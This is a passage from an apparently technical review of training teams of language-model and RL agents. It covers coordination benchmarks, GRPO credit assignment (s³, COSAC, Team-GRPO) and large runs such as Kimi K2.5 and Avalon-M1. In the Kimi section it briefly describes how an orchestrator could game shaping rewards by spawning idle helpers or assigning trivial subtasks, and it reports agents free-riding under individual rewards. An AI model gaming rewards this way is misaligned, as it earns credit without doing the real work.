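Forkel and colleagues obtained a similar effect with ordinary independent PPO by increasing its entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. They proved that with a large enough bonus, every starting point leads to the same joint policy, which treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes that policies are stored as tables of probabilities and that gradient steps are exact and infinitely small. In experiments, they trained neural networks with the bonus and then had each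 agent always take its most probable action. The table shows average Hanabi scores out of 25, with a bonus weight of 0.01 in the middle columns and 0.05 (0.08 for five players) on the right.

| Players | Self-play, low bonus | Cross-play, low bonus | Self-play, high bonus | Cross-play, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
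| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, this simple change beat the best specialised method, which had scored 24.30. But it doesn't work everywhere. In one small signalling game, Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or off without losing reward, give up some reward to reveal the pet, or stop for a reward of 1. Bob then either guesses the pet, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or stops for 1. When revealing the pet took 3 off the reward, agents trained with the high bonus learned to reveal it and earn 7. When it took off 8, revealing would still have earned 2, but agents learned to stop for 1 because Bob's actions were so random that Alice couldn't rely on him to guess correctly even after seeing the pet. In Yokai, a newer test of coordination, the bonus needed to make agents compatible was so large that they learned very little.

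All these cross-play partners came from one research group's code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether that makes the test too easy. They trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, then kept the 11 whose agents did well with their own training partners. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 within an implementation and 4.85 between implementations, so these details made little difference. But the same people wrote all the implementations, and they didn't test different readings of the method's description.

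Agents coordinate less well with partners trained by a different method. In *Overcooked*, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found large drops in performance when agents trained with existing methods met such partners, while its own method did much better. Many tests still use only partners from the same method. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measures cross-play this way, but also pairs its Overcooked agents with people. For Hanabi, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers a public leaderboard and artificial partners trained on more than 100,000 human games.

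### Language models with no shared convention

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave the cat-and-dog game to language models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In their version, revealing the pet reduces the reward by 5, leaving a safe reward of 5. Gemini 3 Pro usually turned the light on to signal a cat, while GPT-5.2 could take the same light to mean a dog, and each described its own choice as natural. Pairs of different models therefore scored well below 5 on average.

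Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually chose the safe option. GPT-5.2 revealed the pet in about 75% of trials, but in only about 5% when the prompt said its partner was an identical copy. It seems to have relied on a copy sharing its convention, although it had no consistent one. Most of the tested models were about a year old when the study appeared, and a few newer ones gave mixed results. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reveal the pet more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

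Language models can use conventions based on words, which ordinary reinforcement learners can't. In one game, models that wrote their policies as code matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order and coordinated almost perfectly. But the alphabetical order of concepts can depend on the language. In English, "cat" comes before "dog", but in German, "Katze" (cat) comes after "Hund" (dog).

Hayler and colleagues then added a few written principles to every agent's prompt, telling it to avoid conventions that could just as well be reversed. Agents in the cat-and-dog game consistently took the safe 5. Across nine tasks, the principles reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2 when these models chose each action directly. Models that wrote code benefited much less. One drawback was that agents kept choosing the safe option even in tasks where partners could have developed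 a convention as they played.

### The case for narrow methods

Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state which assumptions a method needs, which it can do without, and how much retraining it may use. They don't expect any method to work in every setting. A failure outside the stated limits shows where the method stops being useful, but doesn't make it a bad method.

This is a reasonable defence, because generality can reduce performance. In five-player Hanabi, the larger entropy bonus lowered the self-play score from 24.09 to 23.32. In Thakur and Singhal's navigation task, plain MAPPO was best or tied for best when replacements were rare. If a warehouse's robots all come from one supplier and train together, there is little reason to give up an efficient convention to accommodate unfamiliar robots they will never work with.

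The assumptions have to be visible in the results as well as in the description. Independent PPO's four-player score of 24.59 looks almost perfect, but readers can't tell from it that the same agents score 0.31 with partners from another training run.

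## Controlled training of small language-model teams

Hayler and colleagues changed only the prompts of their language models, so the models never learned from playing together. Reinforcement learning can instead train several language models on their joint result. With small models, this takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat the training with one factor changed.

### A language model as a team member

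A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. This makes it a policy, with the text as the history and the next token as the action. To act in an environment, the model writes a command such as move(room), and the surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the text. A message to a teammate is also a command, and its content is added to the teammate's text. Each agent has its own text, so the team fits the Dec-POMDP, although one episode can contain thousands of actions per agent.

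Training can change all of a model's weights or only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Agents can therefore share one large model and still have separate adapters.

PPO also needs a critic, which for a language model means a second large network. Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt k gets the advantage

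Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The update makes every token of the successful attempt more probable. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the comparison identifies good attempts but not the good tokens within them. A pointless detour in a correct answer gets the same credit as the decisive step. Over many attempts this mostly evens out, because detours also occur in wrong answers. If all attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

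### One advantage for the whole team

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, extended this flat credit from the tokens of one agent to the tokens of a team. A team of N agents consists of N copies of one model, and each agent may generate up to L tokens. If |τᵢ| is the number of tokens that agent i generated, the team reward is

R = S × [1 − 0.25 × min(1, Σ|τᵢ| / NL)]

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A successful team loses up to a quarter of its reward for the tokens it used, so any success still earns more than any failure. Eight separate teams attempt each problem, and every token that any member of team g generates gets the advantage

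A_g = (R_g − mean of the eight team rewards) / their standard deviation

Suppose four teams fail, two succeed using 40% of their allowed tokens, and two succeed using 80%. Their rewards are 0, 0.9 and 0.8 respectively, with a mean of 0.425 and a standard deviation of 0.426 across the eight teams. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives every token a score of −1.00 in the failed teams, +1.11 in the teams that used 40%, and +0.88 in the teams that used 80%. All agents in a team share the same score, so even the tokens of an agent that did nothing useful can get +1.11. The method relies on useful behaviour being more common in successful teams.

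The much larger *Avalon-M1* (2026) also trains every agent on one collective advantage, whereas Kimi K2.5 trains only the agent that assigns the work.

In s³, no agent has an assigned role or a fixed turn. Each works on its own copy of the task and chooses when to send a message, to whom, and whether to read the messages it receives. The agents get random names in every episode, so they can't learn a convention such as "agent 1 leads". However, the prompt gives general advice on collaboration and, in one of the two tasks, an example message.

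### Combining private numbers

In the first task, each of four agents receives a number from 1 to 99, and the team has to return all four numbers in ascending order. No agent can succeed without hearing from the other three. Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters, for 200 updates, then tested it six times on 32 new problems.

| | Before training | After training |
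|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1.6% | 93.2% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 1.6% | 34.9% |
| Individual rewards | 1.6% | 12.5% |

All three versions had the same number of attempts to learn from. The imitation version trained on everything that successful teams wrote, including redundant messages, but not on failed attempts. With individual rewards, agents could still send messages, but each earned a reward only if its own list was correct.

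The team reward led to a simple routine in which each agent broadcast its number exactly once. At first, about half the teams had an agent that never sent its number. Later, agents broadcast their numbers repeatedly, and by the end about 80% of teams followed the routine. During the first half of training, teams that already followed it succeeded 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages, on the same problem and with the same version of the model. GRPO could therefore reinforce the routine without assigning credit to individual agents. Most remaining failures were copying errors by agents that had received every number.

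Other designs reward the messages themselves. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards statements and requests for information, and applies each reward only to the tokens concerned. During training in *TeamGym* (2026), agents that each held part of the information changed how they took turns, although the reward didn't measure turn-taking.

### Why individually rewarded agents fell silent

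An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates, so under individual rewards an agent gained from reading messages but not from sending them. During training, the share of agents that read their messages before sending anything rose to 48% under individual rewards and fell to 0.4% under the team reward. In the second half of training, 74% of the failed teams with individual rewards had an agent that never sent a message.

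Late in training, silent agents submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages. In comparisons on the same problem, teams with a silent agent succeeded about six percentage points less often than teams without one. The individual reward reinforced the silent agent's small gain, while the team reward reflected only the team's loss. These are correlations, because agents were not randomly assigned to be silent, but they match what the agents learned.

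The agents' free-riding doesn't seem to have been deliberate. Every version had the same prompt, which stated that the team shared one reward, and agents that stayed silent mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their written thoughts. In 47% of their turns, they planned to send their number. Often a teammate's message interrupted an agent's long first thought, and the agent turned to its inbox and never sent its number. Under the team reward, the typical first thought shrank from at least 700 words to 65, so agents sent their numbers before anything could interrupt them.

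### Searching a maze

In the second task, four agents search a branching maze of 391 rooms for the exit, which is at one of 27 dead ends. Any agent can find it alone, but a full search can take 780 moves, usually more than a single agent's token limit allows. Agents can message each other to avoid searching the same branch.

Jha and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B for 50 updates to imitate scripted explorers, which demonstrated how to claim a branch, report a dead end and read messages. A solo learner trained on matching demonstrations without messages, then on as many individual attempts as the team learner. In the test, four copies of the solo learner worked separately and succeeded if any of them found the exit. This is best-of-N with N = 4, the baseline for judging a cooperating team.

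| Four agents | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual rewards | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Solo training, best-of-4 | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Team reward, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Solo training, no demonstrations, best-of-4 | 12.0% | 15.1% |

Individual rewards did no harm because, according to Jha and colleagues, an agent can reach the exit itself, so its teammates' reports help it earn its own reward. This explains why agents read messages but not why they kept sending them, especially since only the first agent to reach the exit earned anything. They may have kept sending them because claiming a branch keeps rivals out of it, or because the demonstrations had already taught them to. The agents with private numbers started without demonstrations, so the two tasks differ in more than their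 incentives.

The demonstrations also make the maze results weaker evidence that organisation emerged from a shared reward. After reinforcement learning, the teams still used the two types of message from the script, and teams trained without demonstrations did no better than solo agents. However, training with the team reward added 4.7 points to a team that could already coordinate.

Removing messages lowered performance by 19 points, but this overstates their value. Without messages, agents from the same trained team favoured the first door and often searched the same branch. The solo agents spread almost evenly over the three doors because their choices were more random, and best-of-4 did ten points better than the silent team. The communicating team's 9.4-point lead over best-of-4 is the fairer measure.

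### Larger teams

Jha and colleagues tested the same four-agent policies in teams of other sizes. The table gives the lead of s³ in percentage points.

| Agents | Private numbers, lead over imitation | Maze, lead over best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | −8.3 |
| 2 | – | 4.7 |
| 4 | 58.3 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 79.7 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 52.6 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 17.7 | −1.6 |
| 16 | – | 0.0 |

With eight agents, s³ solved more than 20 times as many number problems as the imitation version, which solved almost none. But s³ got worse in larger teams, and at sixteen agents every version did poorly. If each number reaches an agent and is copied correctly with probability 0.98, that agent has all three missing numbers 94% of the time in a team of four, but all fifteen only 74% of the time in a team of sixteen. Copying also gets harder as inboxes get longer.

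In the maze, extra agents help even if they never communicate. If each succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.35, this is 82% with four agents and 97% with eight, which leaves little room for coordination to help. Messages mainly helped smaller teams match larger ones, with four communicating agents doing nearly as well as six solo agents.

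The lead over best-of-N in the maze was statistically significant with six agents. With four, the lead was largest but no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More importantly, each version had a single training run. The six repetitions varied only the test, so the reported uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs. s³ shows, on two tasks with two small models, that a plain team reward can be enough to teach coordination, but it doesn't establish how often that is the case.

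### Cleaners, eaters and an idle cook

All s³ agents share the same weights. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) instead gave each agent its own adapter on a frozen model. They trained with GRPO using one return for the whole team, so agents had to develop any specialisation without individual credit.

Mao and Perrault's models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, couldn't play when they had to choose single moves. One model kept firing a cleaning beam while facing west, although the dirt was to the north. Training didn't help, because GRPO learns from differences in score between attempts and nearly every attempt scored zero. Mao and Perrault instead had the agents choose from a menu of feasible macro-actions, such as "clean dirt" or "put the onion in the pot", and a program carried out the chosen action.

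In Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and agents get no direct reward for cleaning it. The table shows average scores for one of the models.

| | Cleanup, apples | Overcooked, soups | Harvest, apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, no training | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.6 |
| Menu, one shared adapter | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90.4 |
| Menu, separate adapters | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |

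With separate adapters, three agents became eaters and three became cleaners, while the seventh barely moved. The eaters collected 57 to 60 apples each and the cleaners none. These counts add up to nearly twice the average team score, so they can't describe a typical episode. With a shared adapter, all agents tended to behave the same way, and they could not clean and harvest at the same time. Each of these results comes from one training run, and Mao and Perrault checked the split into roles in only one run. The high scores with separate adapters are better supported because they recurred across four models with five runs each, although they varied widely in Cleanup.

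The Overcooked column is for Asymmetric Advantages, a layout where each cook can make soup alone. One cook spent 69% of its choices on loading onions and also did the later steps, while the other waited in 72% of its choices. Neither passed anything over the counter, so the high reward didn't come from handing over ingredients. Mao and Perrault describe this as one worker and one idler. That may be slightly overstated, because the cooks delivered four and two soups when each was alone, fewer than the team's average of 6.8.

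The agents learned to coordinate when the task required it. In Forced Coordination, one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots, so every soup requires a hand-over. Trained teams delivered 7.6 soups on average, and untrained teams delivered none.

The team score can also hide cooperation. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing on a patch once agents eat the last one. Training raised the score only moderately, from 77 to 98 apples in a separate test. But untrained agents had destroyed all six patches by about step 200, while trained agents kept two or three alive to the end, mostly because only about two agents harvested and the rest waited.

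### Credit for agents that act in sequence

Flat credit worked for four agents in s³ and seven in Cleanup, but its noise grows with the team. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, propose individual credit for teams that act in a fixed order, such as a planner, a programmer and a reviewer. An agent's credit is the expected team reward given its action and everything before it, minus the expected reward given only what came before:

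Aₖ = E[R | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[R | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁]

This is related to COMA's advantage, but it applies to agents that act in sequence and includes an action's effect on later agents. COSAC estimates it without a critic. It fits a simple reward model, usually a sum with one term for each agent's action, to the current batch of episodes. It then samples alternative continuations from the current policies and scores them with this model, so it needs no further tests of the team's work.

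Suppose a planner chooses plan A or B with equal probability. Plan A itself adds 0.2 to the reward and plan B adds 0.1. Good code adds 0.6 and poor code adds 0.2, and the programmer writes good code 90% of the time after plan A but only 40% after plan B. The expected reward is 0.2 + 0.56 = 0.76 for A and 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46 for B, with an average of 0.61. Plan A therefore gets a credit of 0.76 − 0.61 = +0.15, of which 0.05 comes from the plan itself and 0.10 from its effect on the programmer. The programmer's credit is measured against the expected reward after plan A, so the plan's own 0.2 cancels out, and good code gets 0.6 − 0.56 = +0.04 while poor code gets 0.2 − 0.56 = −0.36.

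Deshmukh and colleagues first tested this in a game where each agent in turn picks one of four actions. The table shows normalised regret, a measure of how far the reward fell short of the best possible.

| Agents | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat credit | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |

Flat credit did better than COSAC with two agents and about equally well with four. COSAC did better in larger teams, and its lead grew with team size. But the quality of COSAC's credit depends on how well it models the reward. A sum of separate terms can't represent the reward in a two-agent game where it depends on whether the agents' actions match in parity. COSAC's regret in this game was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 for flat credit. Adding a term for every pair of actions lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of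 such terms grows quickly with team size.

There is less evidence from language models. Four Qwen3-0.6B agents answered ten science questions one after another, and the reward depended on their agreeing on the correct answer. The final reward was 0.91 with COSAC and 0.84 with flat credit. When the reward depended on individual correctness, flat credit did slightly better, with a final reward of 0.92 compared with 0.90 for COSAC.

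In a coding team of four Qwen3-1.7B agents, COSAC reduced the average shortfall during training by 61%, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). One of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. COSAC did better on four tasks, the same on two and worse on four. In 22 of 30 runs, both methods ended with the same reward, so the main benefit was faster learning on a few tasks. COSAC also needs a fixed order, which s³ is designed to avoid.

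When agents speak at the same time, a designer can assign credit to a message by comparing it with silence or with another message. Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026), in *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, train speakers that each see one view of a scene and describe it to a listener that sees nothing. Suppose the listener gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 with a speaker's message, 0.3 without it, and 0.55 on average when the message is replaced by the same speaker's other attempts. The comparison with silence, called the difference reward, gives 0.3, while the comparison with other attempts gives 0.05. Silence also changes how many observers the listener believes there are, a problem that replacement avoids. With credit assignment, the trained speakers came within 3.5% of a single model that saw every view.

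Some tasks also provide intermediate rewards. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds credit for the rewards that follow each turn to the team's advantage estimate. Its search teams did much better than teams without learned roles, but both main versions used this credit, so comparing those versions doesn't isolate the credit's effect.

### When rewards depend on the group

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, identify a different problem, which is that GRPO's comparison assumes one attempt doesn't affect the rewards of the others. That assumption fails if, for example, a designer rewards a model for giving answers that differ from each other. An answer unlike the others then raises their rewards, and GRPO subtracts that gain as part of the group mean.

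For a group of K independent responses whose rewards treat all other members alike, Gao and colleagues proved that the average update follows

own reward + α × effect on the others' rewards, with α = −1/(K − 1)

Maximising the group's total reward would require α = +1. GRPO instead slightly penalises help to the others, so each response in effect competes with the rest. The theorem covers GRPO without division by the standard deviation, but adding that division doesn't fix the problem in the paper's tests.

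Suppose three responses are A, A and B, where A has a quality of 1 and B has a quality of 0.3. Each response's reward is its quality plus a bonus equal to the share of the other responses that differ from it, so the rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.3. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of 1.43, which gives B an advantage of −0.13, even though replacing B with a third A would reduce the total reward from 4.3 to 3.

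Gao and colleagues' remedy, Team-GRPO, uses a difference reward. If R(G) is the group's total reward and R(G without k) is the total recalculated without response k, the advantage is

Aₖ = R(G) − [K/(K − 1)] × R(G without k)

Without B, the two A responses earn 2 in total, so B gets 4.3 − 1.5 × 2 = +1.3. Without one of the As, the total is 3.3, so each A gets 4.3 − 1.5 × 3.3 = −0.65. The update now favours B. With only two responses, removing one would leave a single answer to score for diversity, so Team-GRPO uses an estimated baseline instead.

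The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B. In one task, the model had to reproduce the spread of people's answers to survey questions. With two responses per question, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49 because the model almost always gave the majority answer, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. With eight responses, the error was 0.18 for GRPO and 0.08 for Team-GRPO. In open-ended writing with two responses per prompt, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers out of ten from 4.3 to 2.7, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.6. GRPO's first answer was better on average, as expected from a model that concentrates on its best answer.

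The theorem's problem doesn't arise in s³ with the team reward. The eight teams work separately and can't read each other's messages, so nothing one team does changes another's reward. Gao and colleagues state that multi-agent versions of GRPO with baselines from independent episodes are unaffected. If Jha and colleagues had instead compared the four members of one team with each other, every advantage would have been zero, because all four receive the same reward.

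The version with individual rewards is less clear, because it compared each agent with all 32 agents that attempted the same problem, including its three teammates. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, since an agent affects only three of the other 31, but the same calculation shows that helping a teammate carried a small penalty. Raising a teammate's expected reward by 0.31 counted as a loss of 0.01 for the agent that helped. This penalty probably doesn't explain the silence, because an agent would have had no reason to send its number even without it. Comparing each agent only with members of other teams would remove the penalty and make the control cleaner.

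## Records of large training runs with many agents

Training runs with large models cost too much to repeat often, so the evidence consists mostly of descriptions of single runs and tests of the resulting models. Two such runs took opposite approaches to the difficulty of telling how much each agent contributed to the result. Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, trained only the agent that hands out the work, while General Reasoning, the company behind Avalon-M1, trained every agent on the same signal.

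### One learner with frozen helpers

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. In its Agent Swarm mode, an orchestrator splits a task into subtasks, creates helpers that work on them in parallel, and combines their answers. Moonshot says the orchestrator can direct up to 100 helpers over 1,500 steps without predefined roles. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works, calls this the clearest public example of trained orchestration.

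The helpers run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and training updates only the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) says this is because the final answer doesn't show which helpers did their jobs, and because training all the agents together is unstable. Moonshot presents these as reasons for its design, not as experimental results, but they match the theory, because helpers that never learn leave the orchestrator with an ordinary single-agent problem. The orchestrator's environment still changes once, when Moonshot switches from small helpers to larger ones. The drawback of fixed helpers is that they can't learn to work better in a team, for example by writing more useful reports.

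The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, scores the final result. With that reward alone, an orchestrator can end up doing everything itself and never learn to use helpers, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. So r_parallel rewards it for creating helpers. Because it could earn that reward by creating many helpers with no useful work to do, r_finish rewards subtasks that helpers complete. The orchestrator could still collect both rewards by assigning trivial subtasks, so Moonshot shrinks λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, just as Carroll and colleagues faded out their small rewards for handling onions and dishes.

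Moonshot also limits how long an episode may take, which it measures in critical steps. In each stage of the work, the orchestrator takes some steps itself and then waits for its slowest helper:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest helper)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three helpers, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 53 steps, but only 31 are critical: the orchestrator's step and the 30 taken by the slowest helper. If two helpers can share the longest job and need 15 steps each, the total stays at 53 and the critical steps fall to 16. Adding a helper that repeats another's 10-step search doesn't increase the critical steps, so the measure limits time but not wasted computation. Many of the training tasks are also too long for one agent to finish within its limits, which favours splitting the work even though the prompts contain no instruction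 to do so.

On WideSearch, where agents collect many facts from the web into a table, the swarm scored 79.0 and a single agent scored 72.7. The swarm was also up to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, the swarm scored 78.4 and a single agent scored 60.6, but a single agent that cleared its old context when it ran out of room reached 74.9. Much of the swarm's lead on BrowseComp may therefore come from the helpers' extra memory.

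In an outside test, *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had ten models direct helpers from a common pool. Kimi K2.5 kept the most helpers running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of helpers. Kimi K2.5's average score over eight tasks was 32.8, while three other open models scored about 40. The software around the helpers differed from Moonshot's, so the results suggest that Kimi K2.5's skill at directing helpers doesn't carry over very well to a new set-up.

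### A company of agents that all learn

Avalon-M1 has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. Each episode starts with one agent, the CEO, which reads the task and plans an organisation. It can hire up to eight specialists, give each a role such as "Data Engineer", choose their tools and fire them later. All the agents share the same weights.

The agents communicate through a message board with topic channels. For each channel, an agent can choose to receive full posts, short previews or nothing. Messages arrive at the recipient's next turn, so they never interrupt an agent's work. Longer documents, such as plans and research notes, go into a shared archive. Any agent can also open a teammate's work log, which contains everything that teammate has read and written, including its reasoning.

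For each task, *Avalon-M1* adds up the rewards of a team's members in each of 16 attempts, compares the totals, and gives all the team's tokens in an attempt the same advantage, much as in s³. This signal is very noisy because an episode can run to millions of tokens and involve nine agents, and each batch is spread over many of the 147 training environments. General Reasoning averaged out the noise with large batches, which grew from 200 groups of 16 attempts to as many as 900 groups, or 14,400 attempts per update. Its researchers don't know whether this would still work with hundreds of agents.

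A shared reward doesn't by itself favour parallel work. One agent working for ten hours gets the same reward as a team that achieves the same result in two. General Reasoning therefore stopped each episode at a time limit and counted only the reward earned by then. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during the 200 updates. Many of the environments give reward along the way, for example for each test that a program passes, so an unfinished job still earns something. Teams also lost reward for each unfilled place in their hiring budget.

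### What eight specialists added

The team with eight hires scored higher than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. More than half of the total gain came from two benchmarks, one on mathematical proofs and one on professional work. Without those two, the average gain was 1.9 points.

General Reasoning added two controls. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the whole team. In the other, eight agents worked separately, then another copy of the model read their answers and logs and picked one. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

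| | One agent | Eight-hire team | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
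| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

Over the 14 benchmarks with both controls, the team led the eight separate agents by only 0.8 points and the single agent given the same number of tokens by 0.4 points. The team did better than the separate agents on professional tasks and research reports, which require combining many pieces, but it did worse on hard-to-find facts, where one lucky search is enough if the selector recognises the right answer.

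Token use explains much of the team's advantage over an ordinary single agent. Judging by the published scores, longer thinking alone recovered about 80% of the gain on the 11 of these benchmarks where the team beat that agent. Jha and colleagues put this figure at about 60%, which doesn't match those scores. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a similar result for agents whose weights were not trained. On simulated household tasks, a team and a single agent both succeeded 73.9% of the time, although the team had two to three times as much computation during the search for a better set-up.

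The team didn't help with coding. One likely reason is that agents who edit the same program depend on each other's changes, so the work is hard to do in parallel. But the software-repair test has only 51 tasks, so the drop from 27.5% to 23.5% is a difference of two tasks. A team with two hires scored 35.3% on the same test. A smaller team also did best on mathematical proofs, where a team with four hires scored 45.2% and one with eight scored 39.0%. A model can therefore do worse with a large hiring budget than with a small one, even if it has practised with both.

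The team's clearest advantage is speed. To exclude delays from busy servers, General Reasoning reconstructed each agent's working time from its log, counting one second for every 50 tokens written and adding the time its tools took. When an agent receives a message, its clock can't be earlier than the sender's was when the message was sent. The latest clock in the team therefore gives the length of the longest chain of dependent work, the same idea as Moonshot's critical steps. By this measure, the single agent with as many tokens as the team took three times as long as the team, and the eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long. On Terminal-Bench, separate agents took 106 minutes and the team took 32.

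The separate agents were slow partly because the selector had to wait for the slowest of them and then read all eight logs. Stopping once several answers agreed might reduce this delay. On most benchmarks, the team wrote four to eight times as many tokens as an ordinary single agent.

Teams need time to get organised. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, the single agent led at first. Teams with two and four hires overtook it after about 0.4 hours and finished at 19.2 and 19.8 points, compared with 18.5 for the single agent. The eight-hire team finished at 18.1. In a separate test with research reports, using an earlier version of the model, a single agent did better when research time was fixed at three minutes, and a team did better at five, ten or twenty.

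### Lead engineers and reviewers

In 15 environments where teams build software from scratch, Lead Engineers rose from about 1% of the CEO agent's hires during the first 80 updates to 11% by the end of training. Specialists opened the lead's work log 15 times as often as another specialist's, and the CEO opened it 25 times as often.

The lead was mainly the team's chief builder, although General Reasoning describes the change as the rise of a hierarchy. The lead made twice as many calls to production tools as the other specialists and used 6.5% of its calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. When it reported to the CEO, it described the state of the program. In one task, it reported that a chess engine passed 1,150 of 1,270 tests and listed which teammate was working on each group of failures.

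The other specialists increasingly tested and reviewed. Plans that split the program into components fell from 71% to 36% of opening plans, while plans with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%. The share of teams with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Useful reviews were specific, as when an editor noticed that a draft report on a company's shares gave earnings of 15.5 pence per share where the team's own notes had 10.5. Other reviews were wrong. In one, a specialist miscounted the atoms in a ring and wrongly corrected a teammate's accurate description.

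Agents with identical weights therefore divided their labour even under flat credit. Different prompts and histories were enough to separate the roles, and the CEO wrote the prompts itself. The penalty for empty places makes this result harder to interpret because it rewarded hiring whether or not the extra agents were useful, but it doesn't explain why the CEO chose leads and reviewers over more builders.

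The longer time limit is another possible explanation, since bigger jobs may need more structure. Tests on tasks outside the training set make this less likely. On EdgeBench, where the limit stayed at 12 hours, titles containing "lead" rose from about 2% to 8.2% of hires. But nobody trained a team that couldn't hire leads or reviewers, so it isn't clear how much these roles improved the results. The agents may also have picked up these roles from human habits in the original training text.

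### The cost of coordination by team size

General Reasoning measured coordination by adding up the time agents spent on messages, channels, the archive, each other's logs, and hiring and firing. On long tasks late in training, coordination took 12% of working time with a budget of one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. If nine agents each spend 30% of their time on coordination, their remaining time equals that of about 6.3 full-time workers.

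The growth slows down as teams get larger, and a simple model suggests why. Suppose each link between two agents takes up a fraction c of both agents' time. If all n agents are linked to each other, each has n − 1 links and spends a share of its time equal to

c(n − 1)

A reporting tree has only n − 1 links in total, each of which occupies two agents. The average share is then

2c(n − 1) / n

This never exceeds 2c, however large the team. With the best-fitting value of c, the tree formula gives 16% for two agents and 29% for nine, compared with measured shares of 12% and 29%. The formula for a fully linked team fits worse than a flat line.

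The tree formula's good fit doesn't show that the teams communicated like a tree. Specialists spent only 1% to 3% of their time on the CEO, whatever the size of the team. In the larger teams, the share of their time they spent on each other rose from 4.7% early in training to about 11.7% at the end. The fit also depends on counting all use of the archive as coordination. Excluding archive use lowers the average share of an agent's time spent on coordination from 21% to 12.5%, and the tree formula loses some of its advantage.

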